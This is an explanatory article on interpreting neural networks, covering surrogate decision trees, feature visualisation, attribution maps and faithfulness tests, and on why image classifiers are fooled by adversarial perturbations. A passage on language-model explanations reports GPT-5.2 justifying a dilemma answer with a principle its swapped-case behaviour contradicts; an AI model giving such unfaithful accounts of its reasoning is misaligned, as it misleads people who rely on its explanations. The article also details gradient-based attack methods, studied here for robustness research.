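# Explaining neural networks by simplification, visualisation and highlighting, and why their sensitivity to small input changes makes this hard

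## What it means to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many passes through a collection of examples, until the function's outputs mostly match the answers that people have attached to those examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, grade medical scans and write text, but they do not provide reasons for their outputs. The field that tries to supply those reasons is called interpretability or explainable AI. Many of its methods were developed around image classifiers, which take a picture and return the name of what is in it. Classifiers are also the easiest networks to use to show what an explanation must cover.

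### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 200 pixels wide and 200 high has three brightness values per pixel, which makes 120,000 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and then usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

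Suppose a unit has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.2, with weights of 2 and −3 and a constant of 0.1. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.5, the sum drops to −0.4, so the activation is zero.

Image networks arrange many of their units as filters. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations, which are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this design famous, has 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers.

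The last layer has one unit for each possible answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier on 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, so their last layer puts out 1,000 class scores. The highest score wins. A standard formula turns the scores S into probabilities that add up to one:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σₖ exp(S(k))

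A probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell, which is one reason explanation methods often work with the raw score.

Most of these methods also need the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes slightly. For the two-input unit the gradient is (2, −3) as long as the sum is positive: raise the second input by 0.1 and the activation falls by 0.3. Raise it by 0.2 and the rule already breaks, because the activation stops at zero instead of falling by 0.6. Where the sum is negative the gradient is zero and small changes do nothing at all. By chaining such rates backwards through the layers, a computer gets the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to every pixel in a single pass. Simonyan and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the network close to a given picture I₀:

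S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient at I₀

Nothing in the formula gives the distance from I₀ at which it stops being any good.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes the usual way to check that a trained network works. People collect labelled pictures of animals, train the network on some of them, and count it a success if it labels the rest accurately. The test pictures are in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the training data, because they come from the same collection. A child's drawing of a cat would be out-of-distribution for a network trained on photographs, and a high test score is little evidence that the network would label it correctly. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, think the risk from out-of-distribution inputs is small for a network that reads standardised scans of one organ, and much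 higher where future inputs can vary freely.

### Why the weights are not enough

Every number in a neural network can be inspected, but this does not explain how the network reaches its answers. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that the code for a network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, and that students learn to understand those lines. Yet even with all the trained weights, nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom in a system but still does not understand the system.

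Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of explaining neural networks to limits on how far they can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, and they expect object recognition to be like Go because the visual world is full of details that don't follow from any general principle. When they wrote, researchers could not readily shrink ImageNet classifiers below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the smaller versions. Their view is a conjecture about what people will manage, and they accept that someone may find a useful intermediate language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful, based on their own conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise well.

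Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks can be explained, but that the explanations become harder to understand as networks grow. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density and agreed with expert assessments on 77% of test images. On a model of explanation that philosophers of science have discussed since the 1940s, explaining one of its outputs means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. The grade can be deduced from the weights, the connections, the pixel values and the rule that the most probable class wins. This deduction is very long but still valid, so it counts as an explanation. Whether someone understands it also depends on the person, and an engineer may follow an account that a radiologist cannot.

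Erasmus and colleagues treat interpretation as a step that follows explanation. It turns an explanation that somebody cannot follow into one that is easier to understand, perhaps by approximating the original or by covering fewer cases.

Some philosophers reply that an account should not count as an explanation if its audience understands no more than before. The choice of word matters little, but the distinction between explanation and interpretation is useful because it shows where errors can arise. An interpretation can misdescribe the network in a way that a complete list of weights cannot, because it is a different and usually much smaller object. Nearly everything machine-learning researchers call an explanation is an interpretation in this sense.

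### Three routes from one picture

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a cat and a dog. Suppose a network classifies the photograph as "tiger cat" and somebody wants to know why.

One option is to replace the network. A researcher runs many pictures through it, records the answers, and fits a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people read in its place. Erasmus and colleagues describe the common choice for imitating a whole network, a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a cascade of yes-or-no questions. An imagined tree might ask about pointed ears, then about stripes, and end at "tiger cat". (A real tree fitted to raw pixels would ask about the brightness of particular points, which is a good deal less pleasant to read.)

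Another way to explain a network is to find out what its parts respond to. To make a feature visualisation, a computer starts from random noise and follows the gradient, changing the image step by step to increase the activation of one unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents many of these images for GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and some are easy to name. Unit 55 in the layer "mixed4e" is not easy to name, because its images contain cats, foxes and car bodies. If the cat photograph produced a high activation there, it would be natural but wrong to label the unit a "cat detector".

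Another approach, highlighting, uses an attribution map to score each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the network's answer. The scores are usually shown as colour laid over the picture. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues' map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and their map for "boxer" covers only the dog. A sharper version of the "tiger cat" map highlights the cat's stripes.

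The map concerns the network's answer to one photograph, while the feature visualisation concerns the network as a whole and doesn't depend on that photograph. Simonyan and colleagues had already used the gradient of a class score to produce both kinds of picture: an image typical of a whole class and a map for a single input. Surrogate models can also be broad or narrow, since a researcher can fit one to pictures of every sort or only to variations of the cat photograph.

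Erasmus and colleagues call one explanation local relative to another if the things it explains are a subset of the things the other explains. They imagine a network that has learned to output absolute values, h(x) = |x|. Somebody who cares only about positive inputs can use f(x) = x, which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. But for an input of −1, the network gives 1 and the simple formula gives −1. A reader who forgets the restriction to positive inputs will be confidently wrong about negative ones, and explanations of image classifiers rarely have such a clear boundary between the inputs they cover and those they don't.

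### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most people would approve of a map that highlights a cat's face because they would look there themselves, so their approval is evidence about people, not the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a second model trained on explanations written by people will produce sensible text about the network's answers, but there is no guarantee that the text reflects how the network reached them. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

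A faithful explanation can also look wrong. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by whether the background is snow or grass. A map that highlights the snow looks silly, but it correctly shows what the classifier relies on.

Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. Their stricter notion also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. A decision tree that copies a network's answers perfectly would normally meet only the behavioural standard. Researchers can't look up the network's reasoning to compare it with an explanation, so they measure proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,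 a thesis from November 2026, these proxies rest on different assumptions, their results can vary across tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

Philosophers disagree about how worrying this is, and Knoks and Raleigh describe the range of views. Optimists compare simplified accounts of networks to the idealised models of science, which convey understanding although they are strictly false. Critics of explanation requirements in medicine hold that such accounts give only an "ersatz understanding". Knoks and Raleigh see no objection in principle to simplifying, but they point out a difference from science. A modeller who leaves something out of an economic model knows what is missing, whereas nobody knows what a simplified account of a network omits or when the omission will start to matter.

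### The prediction test

A more practical standard is that an explanation should let its reader predict what the network does on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) defines a model's simulatability as a person's ability to make such predictions. A full list of weights fails this standard because no human reader can use it, and an appealing but false explanation fails because it leads to wrong predictions.

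Colin and colleagues ran the test on 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures. Some participants also saw attribution maps with the first five pictures. Nobody saw maps while predicting, because a map that encoded the network's answer would let people score perfectly without learning anything about the network. In the last round, people who had trained without maps correctly predicted the husky-or-wolf classifier's answers 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had trained with Grad-CAM maps.

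None of the six highlighting methods helped on ImageNet pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed because they show where to look but not what to look for, and the two foxes look much alike in the highlighted places. A common automatic measure of faithfulness, which deletes the highlighted pixels and records how far the score falls, did not predict which methods helped people. User ratings were not a reliable guide either. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, users rated explanations that combined several methods among the best, but these did not clearly improve prediction.

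The same test works on explanations in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to answer questions and explain their answers, then had other models predict the answers to closely related questions. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

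If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or a third. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information. But 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car would kill either four men or four women. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue into the men and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

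Using models as predictors is inexpensive, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model standing in for the human reader can bypass the explanation, in which case its score measures how well it guesses on its own. Researchers also seldom know the true rule they hope a reader will recover. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) avoids this problem by training language models to follow a known decision tree over ten named fields. Software agents then see ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and predict the rest. The setting is artificial, but a tool that does poorly in it is unlikely to do well in a harder one.

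Mayne and colleagues took the new inputs from real datasets, because random edits tend to produce out-of-distribution inputs. They let these inputs differ from the original in at most two features, because distant inputs test the predictor's general knowledge more than the explanation. A good score is evidence that an explanation holds for inputs like those in the test, and people naturally assume that the explanation is most reliable for inputs very close to the original.

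Someone can change a neural network's answer by altering a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A reader who has learned a sensible rule from an explanation of the network will predict "cat" and be wrong. The explanation can also change sharply while the answer stays the same, so two readers given explanations for photographs that look identical may learn different rules.

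## Why tiny changes to an input can change the answer

### The discovery

Early arguments for deep networks took it for granted that a network which classifies a picture correctly will do the same for nearly identical pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by searching for the smallest change that would give a wrong answer. They took a picture x, chose a wrong answer l, and looked for a change r that solves this problem:

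minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier, pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). An exact solution is very hard to compute for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by reducing the sum of the change's size and a penalty for any answer other than l.

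The search worked on every picture tested, in every network studied. Small changes to a set of photographs made AlexNet label all of them "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes of this size have almost no effect on the answer. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 pictures of handwritten digits. When they added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. Changes chosen by the search reduced accuracy to zero, though they were only about a sixteenth as large.

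The changes also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Adversarial examples made for one network raised the other's error rate from 2.1% to 5.9%. Enlarging the changes by roughly 60% raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 2.7%. The cause of adversarial examples therefore can't just be an accident of one training run.

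"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also gives an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying the limits for all eight layers gives an overall limit of nearly 800,000. This doesn't prove that any real change grows that much, but a low overall limit would have ruled out adversarial examples.

To compare attacks, researchers fix a limit ε on the size of the perturbation δ. Two limits are common:

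- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, so no single value changes by more than ε
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε, so the whole change has a length of at most ε

The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if it stays within the limit and the network's answer becomes wrong. Neither limit depends on what the picture shows. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed both limits, though nobody would notice.

### How small changes add up

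Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that requires only a weighted sum.

Take a classifier whose score is S = w · x + b, with one weight for each input value. A perturbation δ changes the score by

w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

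Suppose no input value may change by more than ε. Each term is then largest when δᵢ equals ε with the same sign as wᵢ, which makes the term ε|wᵢ|. The greatest possible shift is therefore

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The limit on each value stays the same however many values there are, but the sum gets longer with every extra pixel.

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and every value changes by ε = 1/255, a single brightness step. Each change then shifts the score by only about 0.00004. If all the changes align with the signs of the weights, the total shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. The aligned changes therefore have about 388 times the effect of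 random changes of the same size.

When the scores are converted to probabilities, increasing one class's score by 5.9 while the others stay fixed raises that class's probability from 1% to about 79%. The typical random shift raises it from 1% to 1.015%.

The example depends on the size of the weights. If their average size were inversely proportional to the number of pixels, adding pixels would not increase the greatest shift. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of that number, the shift would still grow, but more slowly.

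The same algebra gives the perturbation needed to flip a classifier that answers "yes" for positive scores and "no" for negative ones. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula that turns the score into its negative by moving every input value by 2|w · x| / Σ|wᵢ| in the direction that opposes the current answer. With the weights above, moving each value by 0.0027 changes a score of 2 to −2. Each move is about two-thirds of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

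Goodfellow and colleagues tested this argument on a classifier that uses a single weighted sum to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in whichever direction most increased the error. The shift is easy to see, but MNIST pictures are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the digits.

### Whether deep networks are linear enough

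A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one. Engineers choose ReLUs, for instance, partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. This suggested a fast attack that treats the gradient as if it were the list of weights:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

J is the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. The attack takes one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues needed a long search. With ε = 0.007, it changed GoogLeNet's answer on an ImageNet photograph. With ε = 0.25, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Training on pictures with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as the error rates were still 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

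The linear account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network can also mislead others. If the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and networks trained on similar data end up with similar weights, the same change should mislead many of them. When Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples that both got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

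Later tests contradicted the strict version of the theory. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If the strict version were true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that a path in the adversarial direction crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that some successful attacks violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

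These findings refute the claim that the network is a single linear function around each picture. Many tiny changes can still add up to a large effect, because a function can bend many times along a path and still rise steadily. But this doesn't explain why training would produce weights that make the network so sensitive to changes that mean nothing to people.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

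Ilyas and colleagues argue that those directions are meaningful. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right answers, and networks learn these patterns because they are trained only for accuracy. If a barely visible texture predicts "cat" as well as ears and tails do, a network can rely on it just as much. An attacker can then change the network's answer by removing or reversing the texture, without altering the ears.

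They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two possible answers, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the answer:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for every input:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

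They call a useful feature non-robust, or more plainly "fragile", if it fails the second test for every such γ. For example, if every cat photograph in a collection were brighter by a thousandth in the same set of pixels, a classifier could use that signal to recognise every cat, but an attacker could reverse it by darkening those pixels by two thousandths.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

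1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture they picked a target class, and perturbed the picture until the classifier put it in that class. The perturbation could have a length of at most 0.5.
3. They relabelled the picture with the target class. A photograph that still looks like a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
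5. They tested the new network on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

The training set looks like nonsense to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new network should have done no better than guessing, or 10% accuracy. It reached 63.3% when the target classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary network trained on the original pictures.

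The perturbation can make a dog look very slightly more like a cat, so the visible content of the images might have been correlated with the random labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which every class took the label of the next class on the list. A network that relied on visible shapes would now learn the same wrong label for each class and misclassify the test photographs, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with shifted labels and 96.6% with ordinary training.

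A control experiment supports their reading. They repeated the procedure with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, which should use few fragile features. The new network, trained with shifted labels, got only 5.8% of the test photographs right and gave the shifted label for 65.5% of them, which means it had learned to recognise the visible shapes but give them the wrong names.

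In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues filtered fragile features out of the training pictures. For each picture, they took an unrelated one and altered it until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. In the table below, robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attack searches for the worst perturbation within the limit.

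| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, length up to 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on filtered pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

These figures are a baseline from 2019, not the current record. A length of 0.5 is still a small change. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it changes each value by a little over two brightness steps. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a better attack might find perturbations that the first one missed.

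The mislabelled-picture experiment is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that networks can learn from them, but it doesn't show that every adversarial example uses one. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial perturbations that don't carry over to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. People can also sometimes recognise the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a single network's perturbation for a picture looks like noise, but that averaging the perturbations from several networks can bring out recognisable shapes, including the outline of a frog.

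Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on fragile features, an explanation of it can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An attribution map that shows only ears and whiskers, for example, would leave out part of what produced the answer. This seems right for complete explanations, but a partial one could still be accurate about the ears if its readers knew how much it omitted.

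### Features that share directions

Another account attributes the weakness to how a network stores features, whether or not the features themselves are fragile. Here "feature" has a slightly different meaning, namely a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a layer represents as a direction. If a layer has two units, its activations are two numbers that give a point on a plane. The more fur there is, the further the point moves along the fur direction.

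A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a layer with n units has room for n. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer can represent more than n features by giving them directions that aren't all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small artificial networks in 2022. They also suggested that it might make networks easier to attack with small changes to the input.

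Suppose a layer with two units has to store five features, and training has arranged their directions to point to the corners of a regular pentagon. A later unit reads a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding the results. If only feature A is present, with a strength of 1, the readout is 1 for A, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes everything except A, which keeps a strength of 0.69. The layer can therefore store five features in two units, as long as they appear one at a time.

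If A is absent and both of its neighbours are present with a strength of 1, the readout for A is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. This survives the subtraction, so the network registers A even though it is absent. The readout for each neighbour is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which does not survive, so the network misses both neighbours.

If all directions v have a length of 1 and aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the readout for feature j is

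vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other features i

where h is the list of activations. The sum is called interference. In natural inputs most features are absent, so most of its terms are zero. An attacker can look for a perturbation that raises many features slightly, each in the direction that pushes the same readout up. The arithmetic is that of the aligned pixel change, with features in place of pixels.

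Nobody can read the features of a real network off its units if they overlap like this, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that rewrites the activations h as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of directions d:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

There are more dictionary items than units, often several times as many. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to reduce

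‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is small when the combination reproduces the activations accurately, and the second is small when few items are active. λ sets the balance between them. Another version drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values of z. If the superposition hypothesis is right and training goes well, each item should correspond to one feature of the network.

It is hard to check whether a sparse autoencoder has found a network's true features, because nobody has a list of them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Researchers also disagree about whether trained networks use superposition the way small artificial ones do.

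### Experiments on superposition and attacks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, started with a toy network whose features they knew. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Such a network packs in more features when each is rarely present, so they controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally went with more damage from attacks. The damage dipped once, where the networks had arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

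They then reversed the experiment by training the toy networks adversarially, which made them store fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

For a real network, they used ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, in versions trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. With the same number of active items, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. In another test, a strong attack raised the average number of active items in the last stage from 126 to 351.

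Gorton and Lewis take better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition, and say they have no hypothesis for what else could cause it. Another possible cause is that a robust network discards fine detail, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. The jump to 351 active items is also ambiguous, because attacked pictures are unusual inputs for the sparse autoencoder as well as for the network.

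Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They calculate each dictionary item's share p of the total activity and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four items with equal shares give F = 4, and F falls towards 1 as one item's share grows to dominate the rest. Dividing F by the number of units measures how tightly the layer packs its features. Adversarial training made networks more robust and increased F on simple tasks where they had spare capacity, but it reduced F when tasks were hard or networks were small. ImageNet is a hard task, so the ResNet18 result fits this pattern, but the increases in F on simple tasks show that a network can become more robust without reducing superposition.

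Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation should succeed if interference is to blame. Their toy network adds up evidence for several classes and must name the class with the most, but it passes everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The perturbation that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

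Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W is the table of weights leading into the narrow layer and w_k is the direction from which the network reads class k. Perturbations found by a standard attack matched this formula with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. The match is less impressive than it sounds. In a linear network the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and the standard attack follows gradients, so the two would agree with or without superposition.

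Their other toy results are stronger evidence. When they gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they kept the layer fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. They also varied how strongly the classes occurred together in the data. With no correlation, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks carried over between them. With strong correlations, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% of attacks carried over. This would explain why independently trained networks share weaknesses.

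Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a widely used design for image networks, with a narrow layer placed just before the final scores. In one example, an attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". Across many attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, they compared these side effects with those predicted from the overlap between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had only two dimensions for ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten, where the overlap accounted for little of what the attacks did. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3%.

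Networks without a narrow layer can end up in a similar state. Weight decay is a common training penalty on large weights. Strong weight decay concentrated the activations into about six dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An ordinary ResNet18 also computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 dimensions, so some class directions must overlap.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes a link between the two accounts. Fragile features take up room in a network, and adversarial training makes them useless, so the network drops them and can store the remaining features with less overlap. Elimadi tested this in the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, after multiplying 30 features by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them fragile. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at each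 of four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

The toy network's design nearly guarantees this result. A fragile feature in this network cannot exceed 0.2, while the attacker's limit, a tenth of the average input length, is roughly 1. The attacker can therefore make a change several times larger than any fragile feature. Dropping a fragile feature also adds very little to the network's error, because the error depends on squared values and the robust features are 30 times larger. Fragile patterns in photographs may have nothing to do with low amplitude, and Elimadi names tests on real networks as the next step.

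The toy experiments show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say they have not shown that it is necessary, and the classifier of 3s and 7s suggests that it isn't. That classifier has no hidden layer to pack features into, yet a small change to each pixel raised its error rate to 99%.

The deciding experiment for real networks would be to remove superposition from an image classifier, change nothing else, and attack it again. If interference is the main cause, most adversarial examples should disappear. If fragile features are the main cause, the classifier should stay almost as easy to fool, because the faint patterns would still be in the photographs and would still predict the answers. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this in ResNet18, so their evidence from a real network covers only the effect of robustness on superposition, not the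 effect of superposition on robustness.

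## Simplification: replacing the whole network with something smaller

Researchers simplify a whole network by building a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs and studying that model instead. If the network classifies a slightly altered photograph of a cat as an ostrich, a faithful replacement must do the same. Researchers usually check replacements on ordinary test data, which contains no such altered photographs, so the check can't show whether a replacement reproduces these errors.

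### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

The basic recipe takes a few lines of code. An example in *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, goes as follows:

1. Train a network on labelled data.
2. Run the network on the same inputs and record its answers.
3. Train a decision tree on those inputs, using the network's answers in place of the original labels and allowing at most three questions on any path.

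The network can label any input, including invented ones, so there is no shortage of examples for the tree. Trees trained directly on data do run short, because every question splits the data and the questions near the bottom rest on very few cases. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), exploited this in an algorithm called TREPAN. It grows a tree one question at a time, and always expands the leaf (end point) with the highest value of

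reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at a leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A leaf that receives 5% and agrees on half scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. TREPAN therefore expands the first leaf before the second, even though the first already agrees with the network more often.

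TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples before it chooses a question. If too few training examples reach the leaf, it invents more that fit all the answers leading there, drawing each value from the range seen in the training data, and has the network label them. A question can combine conditions, such as "are at least two of these three true?" Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 questions and measured fidelity on test examples:

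| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were small, with 9 to 12 questions on average, and more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. But accuracy doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often a tree agrees with the network. On DNA promoters, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network, so some of its correct answers were on examples the network got wrong.

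These tasks have at most 64 features, and most of the features mean something to a specialist. Pixels are harder, because a question about the brightness of one point says little about a picture. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore gave each question a filter w that covers the whole picture. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

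p = σ(β(w · x + b))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed list of class probabilities, and the answer comes from the leaf that the picture most probably reaches. To explain an answer, a reader looks at the filters along the path. In a small tree trained on handwritten digits, one filter near the bottom separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8.

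Frosst and Hinton trained a decision tree eight levels deep on the correct MNIST labels, and it got 94.45% of the test digits right. Training on a blend of those labels and a neural network's predictions raised this to 96.76%, compared with 99.21% for the network. They don't report fidelity, which is how often the tree and the network agree, but the accuracies limit it. The two must disagree on between 2.45% of the digits (the gap between their accuracies) and 4.03% (the sum of their error rates). On a harder collection of letters, the tree reached 81.0% and the networks it imitated 95.9%, so fidelity was at most 85.1%.

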